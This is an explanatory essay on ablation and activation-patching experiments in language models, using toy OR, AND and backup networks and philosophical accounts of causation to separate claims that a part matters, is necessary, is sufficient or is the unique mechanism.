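# What ablation and intervention experiments on AI systems show about necessity and unique mechanisms

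## Ablation experiments and the claims they are used to support

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of a trained neural network while it runs and measure what the network can no longer do. The logic is that of lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what people or animals lose after damage to it. Ablation experiments on neural networks belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field exists because engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it, so researchers have to examine and intervene on its internals to find out.

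In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts one of the essay's demonstrations, which used Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model from Alibaba. Given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, the model answered "Scar", the film's villain. Goodfire had picked out a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of the model influenced the others in producing an answer. With those 18 removed, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and its probability for "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, the probability was 0.91.

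Yavuz calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control, and that seems right. The random neurons rule out the explanation that the model is fragile and that removing any 18 neurons would have had the same effect. But Yavuz also notes that the public write-up omits how Goodfire settled on 18, how it "removed" the neurons, and what happens when only some of them are removed. These gaps matter a good deal for what one can conclude.

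### Neurons, layers and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes a new vector from the current one and adds it back in, so later layers work on the sum of everything before them. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and its residual stream holds 5,120 numbers per token.

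Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text by assigning a weight to each earlier token and adding a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current position. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Each neuron has an activation, a number the network computes for every token, and an output vector, which is fixed after training. Neuron *i*, with activation *aᵢ* and output vector *dᵢ*, adds *aᵢdᵢ* to the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each layer, about 1.6 million in total, so the Lion King group is roughly one neuron in 90,000.

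After the last layer the network turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula (exponentiate each one, then divide by the total) converts them to probabilities. Researchers usually follow the difference between two logits, the margin:

*m* = logit(correct answer) − logit(chosen wrong answer)

With Scar as the correct answer and Simba as the wrong one, a positive margin puts Scar ahead and a margin of zero is a tie. A margin of 2 makes Scar *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as Simba. The effect of intervening on a set of neurons *S* is the drop in the margin:

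Δ(*S*) = *m*(clean run) − *m*(run with *S* changed)

An ablation flips the model's preference when the drop it causes is larger than the initial margin. The same drop can therefore change the answer when that margin is narrow but not when it is wide, so a reported change in the answer reflects the initial margin as well as the size of the drop.

### What an intervention does to a run

Ablation changes a model's activations during a forward pass, which is one run of a prompt through all the layers. To ablate a neuron, the researcher replaces its activation *aᵢ* with another value *aᵢ*\* and lets the calculation continue. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by (*aᵢ*\* − *aᵢ*)*dᵢ*, and every later layer works from the altered vector, so the measured effect includes how those layers respond. To ablate an attention head, the researcher replaces the head's whole output vector.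 The weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, don't change, so the next forward pass is normal.

Removing a neuron always means replacing its activation with another value, which the experimenter has to choose. Zero is the obvious choice. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a separate set of prompts, and resampling uses its activation on some other prompt. The choice can determine the result. If a neuron's activation is large but hardly varies between prompts, replacing it with zero changes the residual stream a lot, while replacing it with the average barely changes it.

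Activation patching, which some researchers call an interchange intervention, also copies in a value from a different run, but the researcher chooses the source prompt for its content. Suppose a model is answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A researcher can overwrite a few neurons with their activations on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the answer changes to Simba, those neurons plausibly carry something related to the simpler question's answer, although disruption alone could cause the same change.

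*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses the technique to restore selected neurons and examine what happens inside models when a question gains a negation. Restoring 256 of these neurons raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies its probability by about 57, and lowered the alternative answer's by 2.47. On the paper's normalised scale, the gap between the two answers shifted by 24.7%, against 0.1% for matched random neurons. In Gemma 3-4B-IT, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 22.0% and −0.3%. The selected neurons had a far larger effect than the random ones, but they account for only about a quarter of the scale, so most of the change could still come from other parts of the model.

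Researchers can observe a neural network more completely than a brain. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, a 2025 article on research at Anthropic, contrasted the complete record of which neurons in a model were active at each step with the fuzzy picture from a brain scan. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on Cammarata's work, draws the same contrast with living organisms in general, because getting information is a major obstacle in most natural sciences, while researchers studying a neural network start with all of it.

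Besides having complete information, the researcher can change a single number at a single token, leave every other number at that point alone, and run the identical prompt with and without the change. A brain lesion destroys whatever tissue lies in its path. The brain then reorganises over weeks or months, and the experimenter has no undamaged copy of that brain at that moment for comparison.

Rounding in computer arithmetic limits how exactly an experiment on a network can be repeated. Yavuz ran some experiments in a low-precision number format and then repeated a sample of them with a different batch size. The largest discrepancy in the measured effect was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. A discrepancy of that size matters little when a margin moves by several logits, but it could hide a small interaction between two neurons.

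### Capacities and their parts

An exact intervention on a neuron is informative about an ability only if we can say what the ability is, including the conditions under which the system has it. Yavuz put 20 two-step questions of the Lion King kind to three small models. Qwen3-1.7B answered every single step correctly when the steps were asked separately, but it answered only 12 of the 20 combined questions, and 14 when Yavuz reworded them. The model can therefore answer some two-step questions in some wordings. Any claim that a part of the network underlies this ability is limited to those questions and wordings, and the Goodfire result, as Yavuz reports it, concerns one riddle.

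"Functional Analysis", a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins, gives the best-known philosophical account of how to explain a capacity. On this account, one explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities, organised so that exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original one. An assembly line can build a car, for example, because each station does a much simpler task and the stations are arranged so that these tasks together produce a car. Such an analysis explains more when the component capacities are much simpler than the original and different in kind from it. It explains very little if one of them is the original capacity under another name.

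On Cummins's account, a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the larger system. The heart functions as a pump relative to the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen and food around the body. The same is true of neurons. Naming a group of neurons after a film suggests a capacity to recall facts about the film, but the experiment measured which of two names was the model's top answer to one riddle.

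An obvious way to analyze the question of who killed the main character's father is to split it into two steps, identifying the main character and then identifying who killed that character's father. This analysis doesn't specify which neurons, if any, carry out each step. Similarly, someone who multiplies 34 by 27 on paper multiplies single digits, carries and adds, but nobody expects to find a separate piece of brain tissue for each operation. A mechanism consists of the parts and interactions that produce a capacity, so describing one requires the further claim that particular parts of the system match the steps. Ablation is supposed to supply evidence for that claim.

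In the Lion King case that evidence is ambiguous. Yavuz found that when the small models fail on a two-step question, they typically answer with the intermediate name, so "Simba" is an expected answer if the second step fails for almost any reason. The 18 neurons might carry out the step from Simba to Scar, or they might supply general background about the film, without which the model answers with the film's most famous name. Either explanation would produce the two probabilities, 0.24 and 0.91, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons.

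If Cammarata is right about neurons in general, one could also check by reading off what each of the 18 responds to. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes the essay's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The commentary describes the work as solid but in some ways overstated. Even if the essay's claims hold in full, knowing what activates a neuron does not show what its output contributes to a given answer.

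### Six claims from one result

People draw conclusions of very different strength from a result like Goodfire's. In plain words, and roughly from weak to strong, they are:

1. The part matters here. Overwriting these 18 neurons changes this model's answer to this riddle.
2. The part is indispensable. Without these neurons, Qwen3-32B cannot answer the riddle.
3. The part is enough. Keep these neurons, ablate everything else, and the model still answers "Scar".
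4. The part computes X. These neurons carry out a step one can name, such as getting from Simba to the killer of Simba's father.
5. The part is the only mechanism. Nothing else in Qwen3-32B could produce the answer.
6. Any system with this capacity needs such a part. Another model, or a person, would have to answer the riddle in the same way.

Goodfire's numbers are about as good evidence as a single experiment can give that the neurons matter. Showing that they are indispensable takes more evidence, because perhaps five of the 18 neurons caused all the damage and the other 13 contributed nothing. Yavuz's tests on smaller models make this quite plausible.

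Testing whether a part is enough to produce an ability requires a different experiment from ablation, and the word "sufficient" can confuse the two. Yavuz describes a demonstration like Goodfire's as an "existence proof" for a sufficient intervention, meaning that removing the neurons is enough to change the answer. This does not show that the neurons alone are enough to produce the ability, just as cutting a car's fuel line stops the car but a fuel line alone cannot make it run.

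Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, where the model has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. On questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they also reported small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and they could change the output by steering those neurons. The claim that neurons encode these steps needs evidence about what information the neurons carry, which a fall in accuracy does not provide.

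The two strongest claims are about the rest of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons and every other system that can answer the riddle, none of which the Lion King experiment tested. Supporting these claims would require searching for alternatives and finding none, and one successful removal does not do that.

The ordering from weak to strong is only rough, because necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If a town has two water mains that can each supply it alone, each main is sufficient and neither is necessary. An engineer who shut off one main and saw the taps still running would be wrong to conclude that it did nothing. An ablation that leaves a model's answer unchanged can mislead in the same way.

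## Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness in a small worked network

The engineer with two water mains drew a conclusion from one test, but that conclusion required three tests: shutting off each main alone, then both together. Nobody can run every such test on a language model, because its parts form too many combinations. A network with two internal parts has few enough combinations that we can list them all and check each claim against every result.

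### Definitions

Researchers call a subset of a network's parts and connections a circuit when they propose it as the mechanism of some behaviour. To test a circuit, they run it with everything outside it ablated and see how closely its output matches the full network's. The closeness of the match is the circuit's faithfulness. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an exact version. Slightly simplified, a circuit *C* of a network *f* is faithful if

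|*f_C*(*z*) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ δ for every input *z* in a set *Z*

Here *f_C*(*z*) is the output when the parts in *C* compute as usual and every other part stays at a fixed replacement value. The verdict depends on the network, the inputs, the replacement values and the tolerance δ, which is the largest error that still counts as a match. With these four fixed, the claims are:

- A circuit is **sufficient** if it is faithful.
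- A part is **necessary** under a stated removal if the network stops being faithful without it. It is **indispensable** if every faithful circuit contains it.
- A circuit is the **unique** mechanism in a network if it is the only minimal faithful circuit. Minimal means that no smaller selection of its parts is also faithful.

The last definition needs the word "minimal" because, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, a full model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

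One faithful circuit is enough to show sufficiency, but a single overlooked circuit can refute a claim that a component is indispensable or that a mechanism is unique. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) accordingly defines a "vital set" of neurons as one that shares at least one neuron with every sub-circuit able to produce the behaviour. Even counting only pairs, the neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion groups.

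Even sufficiency is hard to show, because the definition covers every input in *Z* and researchers usually test only a sample. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in small image classifiers, once by testing sampled inputs and once with a verification program that proves faithfulness over a whole region around each input. On handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling were faithful throughout the region. The circuits found by sampling were slightly smaller than the certified ones, with about 13 neurons compared with 16.

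### Three networks with two parts

Each network below has an input *X*, two internal parts *A* and *B*, and an output *Y*, all of which are either 0 or 1. *A* always copies *X*. The capacity being studied is to output *Y* = *X*, and ablating a part sets it to 0.

- In the **OR network**, *B* also copies *X*, and *Y* = *A* OR *B*, so *Y* is 1 if at least one part is 1.
- In the **AND network**, *B* also copies *X*, and *Y* = *A* AND *B*, so *Y* is 1 only if both parts are.
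- In the **backup network**, *B* = *X* AND NOT *A*, and *Y* = *A* OR *B*. *B* switches on only if the input is 1 and *A* is off.

Each cell gives the values of *A* and *B*, then the output *Y*.

| Run | OR network | AND network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 1, no change | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| *X* = 1, set *A* to 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| *X* = 1, set *B* to 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
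| *X* = 1, set both to 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| *X* = 0, no change | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| *X* = 0, set *A* to 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| *X* = 0, set *B* to 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |

With only two parts, removing *B* leaves only *A*, so one run tests both whether *B* is necessary and whether *A* is sufficient. The OR network still produces the output when either part is removed, so each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. It fails only when both are removed. The AND network fails when either part is removed, so both parts are necessary and neither is sufficient.

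These verdicts hold for ablation to 0. If an experimenter sets *A* to 1 in the AND network instead, the output equals *B*, which equals *X*, so the network is right on both inputs and *A* no longer looks necessary. Mean ablation can have the same effect. Suppose *X* is 1 on nine prompts in ten, so that the average of *A* is 0.9, and the network computes AND by checking whether *A* + *B* exceeds 1.5. With *A* fixed at 0.9, the sum is 1.9 when *X* is 1 and 0.9 when *X* is 0, so the output is always correct. Calling *A* necessary without naming the replacement value implies that every way of removing it breaks the network, which is false here.

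Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two directions of patching. Both need a corrupted prompt, an altered version of the original that should no longer produce the answer. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the original run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the original run into the corrupted run to see what restores it. Suppose *X* = 1 is the original prompt and *X* = 0 is the corrupted one. Noising *A* sets it to 0, which breaks the AND network but leaves the OR network working. Denoising *A* sets it to 1 while *X* is 0, which restores the OR network's output but not the AND network's. Noising therefore detects *A*'s role only in the AND network, and denoising detects it only in the OR network.

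This matters for automated searches, most of which use noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the smallest faithful circuit keeps every branch of an AND but only one branch of an OR. They therefore also ask whether a circuit is complete, meaning that the network loses the ability when the circuit is removed. In the OR network, {*A*} is faithful but incomplete, because removing *A* doesn't change the output.

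The two ways of testing sufficiency give different results for *B* in the backup network. In a normal run, *B* is 0 and contributes nothing. If the experimenter ablates *A* and lets *B* compute, *B* switches on and the output is correct, so *B* counts as sufficient. In denoising, the experimenter copies the 0 from the normal run into the corrupted run, which has no effect. The results differ because ablation tests what *B* can do without *A*, while denoising tests what *B* contributes when *A* is present. Some attention heads in language models behave much like *B*.

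The OR and backup networks also have the same output in every row of the table, and they would for any other values of *A* and *B*. Setting *A* to *a* gives the output *a* OR *X* in both networks, setting *B* to *b* gives *X* OR *b*, and setting both gives *a* OR *b*. An experimenter who records only outputs therefore cannot tell two working pathways from one pathway and a spare. Recording *B*'s activation in a normal run distinguishes them.

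### A necessary part that the network can do without

In the AND network the necessary parts are also indispensable, and it is tempting to think this always holds. Hadad and colleagues give an example, built for another purpose, in which it fails. Their network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six internal parts:

- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ XOR *x*₂, which is always 0

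The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Equal values cancel in pairs, so *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and the output is *x*₂.

If *v*₁ is ablated, everything left cancels and the output is 0 on every input. This total failure does not show that the capacity requires *v*₁, because the circuit {*v*₂, *v*₄} computes *x*₁ XOR *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is *x*₂, without it. The network therefore loses the capacity when only *v*₁ is removed but keeps it when *v*₁, *v*₃ and *v*₅ are removed together.

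Hadad and colleagues use the example to show that some tests of whether a circuit is minimal are weak. The circuit {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} is faithful, and dropping any one of its parts breaks it, but dropping *v*₂ and *v*₃ together leaves {*v*₁}, which works perfectly. Checking a circuit's parts one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuit needs all of them.

Such cases cannot arise if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. If a faithful circuit lacks the part *P*, adding every other missing part leaves it faithful, so removing *P* alone does not break the network. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain each part whose removal alone breaks the network. If a faithful circuit consists entirely of such parts, it is the only minimal one.

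A single ablation can thus support a strong conclusion if monotonicity holds. There is little reason to assume it does for a language model, because some parts lower the score of the correct answer, and adding them to a working circuit can break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that a faithfulness test is monotonic if it covers a wide enough continuous range of inputs and replacement values and a further technical condition holds. They ran such tests only on small image classifiers, because verification programs cannot yet handle the largest models.

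### Why faithfulness does not pick out a circuit

The OR network has two minimal faithful circuits, {*A*} and {*B*}, and one might hope that some further criterion would decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that one popular criterion cannot. (The title recalls a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.)

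Let *X* be 1 with probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1. The four candidate circuits are the empty one, {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*}. Each predicts the network's output by assuming that any part outside the circuit is stuck at 0 and that intervening on that part changes nothing. A circuit's error is the probability that its prediction is wrong. Going through the cases gives these errors:

| Experiment | Empty | {*A*} | {*B*} | {*A*, *B*} |
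|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | *p* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *A* to 0 | *p* | *p* | 0 | 0 |
| Set *A* to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − *p* | 0 |
| Set *B* to 0 | *p* | 0 | *p* | 0 |
| Set *B* to 1 | 1 | 1 − *p* | 0 | 0 |

The row with no intervention shows ordinary faithfulness. The empty circuit always predicts 0, so it is wrong whenever *X* is 1. The other three circuits are never wrong in this row, so they tie on faithfulness.

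Choosing the smallest circuit narrows the tie to {*A*} and {*B*} but cannot break it. Swapping the labels *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two parts alike, whether for small size or another kind of simplicity, must rate the two circuits equally. Choosing the smallest circuit also excludes {*A*, *B*}, the only candidate that describes the whole network.

Interventions on single parts distinguish the tied circuits. When an experimenter sets *A* to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {*B*} ignores *A* and predicts *Y* = *X*, so it is wrong whenever *X* is 0, which has probability 1 − *p*. By symmetry, {*A*} fails when the experimenter sets *B* to 1. Only {*A*, *B*} has no errors in any row. The published proof uses the rows that set a part to 1, but ordinary ablation would also work here, since {*A*} wrongly predicts that the network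 will fail without *A*.

In the paper's terms, the additional experiments make the problem identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles out one of the allowed explanations. As long as one candidate predicts every result correctly, more experiments can only shrink the set of tied explanations. While several remain, the paper recommends reporting the tie, for example as "either pathway suffices", rather than choosing one explanation arbitrarily.

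Identifying a circuit among four candidates is still a modest achievement. The OR network and the backup network cannot be told apart by their outputs, so {*A*, *B*} would be selected in both, and that result does not show whether *B* works all the time or only as a backup. The toy problem is also easy because the interventions that separate the pathways are known in advance, whereas finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in simulations built on maps of real nervous systems, also warns that such circuits are generally not unique.

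### INUS conditions, overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long argued about cases with the same structure as these networks. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked what investigators mean when they conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby. Mackie's answer was that it was "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition, from the initials. In symbols, the fire occurs if and only if

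(*A* and *C*) or *D*

where *A* is the short circuit, *C* is everything else needed for a short circuit to start a fire, and *D* covers all the other ways a fire could start. Neither *A* nor *C* is enough alone.

Mackie stressed that one can know that *A* fits this formula without being able to specify *C* or *D*. A good ablation result puts us in roughly this position. Goodfire's experiment supports the claim that the 18 Lion King neurons, as a group, were a non-redundant part of some condition that produced "Scar". It leaves *C*, the rest of what the model needed, and *D*, the other routes to the answer, almost entirely unspecified. A claim of sufficiency requires specifying *C*, and claims of indispensability or uniqueness require knowing what is in *D*. Mackie also held that causal statements are relative to a "causal field", the range of cases in which one is looking for a difference.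 Here, the set *Z* of inputs plays that role.

The OR network corresponds to Mackie's case of a man hit in the heart by two bullets at once. He would have lived if neither bullet had hit him, but removing just one would not have saved him. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mackie thought our ordinary concept of a cause doesn't settle whether either bullet caused the death.

The backup network corresponds to a different case, one of preemption. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent somebody else to do it. Mackie still counted Smith and Jones as the cause, because the alternative route was not in operation. On the same reasoning, *A* is the cause of the output in a normal run of the backup network, even though removing *A* does not change the output.

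Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses these cases in interpretability. Most causal methods in the field use a counterfactual test, which counts a part as a cause if the output would have been different without it. Mueller argues that this test systematically misses overdetermined causes. Preempted causes are easier to find, because a researcher who already knows about *A* can remove it and search again for parts that now matter. In the OR network, removing *A* has no visible effect, so the researcher has no known cause to start from and may have to search over sets of parts. Mueller recommends also injecting a high activation where a part is normally inactive. In the OR network this finds both parts, as the last two rows of the first table show.

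We know less about how often this problem arises in practice. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in neural networks are often additive, meaning that each part contributes a measurable share and removing one causes a partial loss. Chen and colleagues treat these structures as a third type alongside AND and OR. Their experiments on language models a year later also found OR structures, which typically joined several backup paths for the same function. I think "backup" here could mean that the paths work at the same time or in turn.

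Mueller also argues that causal dependence is not transitive: *C* can depend on *B*, and *B* on *A*, without *C* depending on *A*. The standard example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the backup network, removing *A* corresponds to the boulder, *B* switching on to the ducking, and the correct output to the survival.

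A search that keeps only parts with an effect on the final output can leave out how the network builds its intermediate results. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature (a pattern of activation that researchers could interpret) that helps the model continue numbered lists, but its circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target. The new circuit contained earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This is a single case, but the omission was large, because the missing parts explained how the model recognises a numbered list.

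### Which parts belong to a mechanism

The spare part in the backup network shows that whether a part makes a difference and whether it belongs to the mechanism are separate questions. The best-known test for belonging is mutual manipulability, from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part belongs to the mechanism of a capacity if one can change the capacity by intervening on the part and change the part by intervening on the capacity. For example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. Disabling a certain touch-sensitive neuron interferes with the retreat, and tapping the worm's head to make it retreat causes the neuron to fire. The corresponding experiments on a language model would be to ablate a neuron and check whether the answer fails, and to give the model the question and check whether the neuron becomes active.

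Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, set out the main objection to the second half of the test. A clean experiment on whether one thing influences another must change the second only through the first. But the neuron's firing is part of the retreat, and nobody can change the whole retreat without changing some of its parts directly, so the clean experiment the test requires is impossible.

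Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied in 2021 by treating a capacity as a process that leads from an input to an output. Experimenters then intervene on the input, and no longer on the capacity as a whole. On the revised test, a part belongs to the mechanism if three experiments succeed:

1. Inhibiting the part while supplying the input changes or prevents the output.
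2. Stimulating the part produces the output.
3. Supplying the input, in conditions where the output follows, activates the part.

The part's activity must also be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three.

No part of the three toy networks passes Craver and colleagues' test. In the OR and backup networks, inhibiting either part leaves the output unchanged. In the AND network, stimulating one part while the input is 0 doesn't change the output. Craver and colleagues can accept this because they offer the test only as a sufficient condition, so a part can fail it and still belong to the mechanism. They give the example of kidneys. People have two, either can regulate the concentration of the blood, and removing one normally shows no effect.

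Baumgartner and Casini object that the reply gives up what made the original test attractive, because if failing the test proves nothing, researchers cannot use it to show that a part lies outside the mechanism. They also describe a system in which a part passes all three experiments although the input never influences the output through it. The part responds to the input only in one background condition and affects the output only in others, so it passes if researchers run the experiments in different conditions. Researchers could make the same error with a language model if they showed on one set of prompts that a neuron responds to the question, and on another that it influences the answer. To avoid this, they would have to hold the prompt fixed, block the other pathways, and check whether a change in the input still reaches the output through that neuron.

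In *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, Couch offers a rival account of which parts are relevant. Craver and colleagues describe it as building on INUS conditions, so that a part is relevant if it is a necessary member of some set of parts that is jointly sufficient for the capacity. They think this may help with redundancy. If we extend the account to parts that are sufficient alone, both parts of the OR network qualify. So does *B* in the backup network, even though *B* does nothing in a normal run. Whether that is right depends on whether we want to explain how the network produces its answer now or why it would still produce it after damage.

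## What is put in place of the removed part

In the AND network, part *A* was necessary when the experimenter set it to 0 but unnecessary when they set it to its average. The same problem arises in language models, because their parts have no value that means "off".

### The usual replacement values

A neuron's activation on a given prompt is the sum of two parts, *a* = μ + ε, where μ is its average over some set of prompts and ε is its deviation from that average on this prompt.

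Setting the activation to zero deletes both pieces. But training doesn't usually make zero mean "no information", and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. If μ is large, the later layers have always worked with a large value, so zero is an extreme input to them. Models trained with dropout are an exception, because dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training. However, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that dropout also encourages a network to spread its work over redundant parts, which makes it harder to analyse.

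Mean ablation deletes ε, the activation's deviation from its average, and leaves the average μ. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count this as an advantage because it lets researchers study one narrow task while generic grammar processing continues. What the ablation removes therefore depends on the prompts used to compute the average. An average over questions about capital cities still carries the information that the prompt is a question about a capital city. The average may also be a value the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on half the prompts and at 10 on the rest, its mean is 5, and the later layers may respond to 5 in a way that resembles neither their response to 0 nor their response to 10.

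Resampling keeps the neuron's mean activation μ but replaces ε, its deviation from the mean on the current prompt, with ε′, its deviation on another prompt. The new value is one the neuron actually takes, but it carries information about the wrong prompt.

Patching from a chosen prompt narrows the change further. A standard test is indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers pair this prompt with a version that has three unrelated names, so that patching removes information about the names and leaves nearly everything else. Someone has to write a suitable pair, which is easy when one or two words carry the relevant information but may be impossible for a broader ability. The replacement still depends on the original prompt, so it can leak information that helps the model.

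### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, while "spoofing" inserts information that is false or conflicts with what the other parts carry.

In one example, a classifier sees only two inputs and relies entirely on one part to tell them apart. Without that part's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If an experimenter instead replaces the part's value with its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite. Most people would say that only the first number measures what the part contributes.

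Their proposal, optimal ablation, is to replace the part with whichever constant does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*X*; *A* = *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *M*(*X*) is the model's normal output on prompt *X*, *M*(*X*; *A* = *a*) is its output with part *A* fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. Gradient descent finds a good constant *a*, usually starting from the mean.

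No uninformative replacement does less damage than the best constant. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss with the part fixed at *a*. Any method that picks its replacement independently of the prompt, such as zero, the mean or random resampling, has a loss equal to the average of *g* over the values it picks, which cannot be lower than the minimum of *g*. Any extra damage these methods do must therefore be spoofing.

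The extra damage was large on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. It was 88.9% of the loss under patching from a matched prompt, so patching seems to cause little spoofing when a good match exists.

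Optimal ablation can rate a part as unimportant even when the network uses it. In the AND network, the best constant for *A* is 1, which leaves the output correct on every input, and by symmetry the same is true of *B*. Optimal ablation therefore tests whether the output needs information that only *A* carries, which is a narrower question than whether the network uses *A*. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a well-chosen constant could activate mechanisms the network doesn't normally use, but they think this is unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

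### States the network never normally reaches

A replacement value can be normal on its own and still produce an abnormal combination of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' activations always fall within a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (*r*, 0) into (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, at a distance of *r*√2 from the centre. The same thing can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also tested three common intervention techniques on real models, and all three produced activations outside the models' usual distribution.

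Differences from the model's normal activations are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they matter if they activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. The intervention can then produce the expected answer by a route the model never uses on its own.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such cases deliberately. In four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they planted extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. Switching off a planted pathway showed which successes had depended on it. Measuring how far the altered activation was from normal ones failed to identify these misleading successes. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, so the misleading interventions tended to look more normal than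 the genuine ones. A better check limits later neurons to their usual ranges and measures how much of the answer disappears. It worked well when single neurons left their ranges, but was unreliable when each neuron looked normal and only the combination was unusual.

In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where the figure was about 30% for a method that trains an intervention to succeed without using the directions that normally carry the answer. This suggests that ordinary patching is fairly safe and that optimised interventions deserve more suspicion, although checking neuron ranges would miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

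### A group of neurons that passes the usual tests

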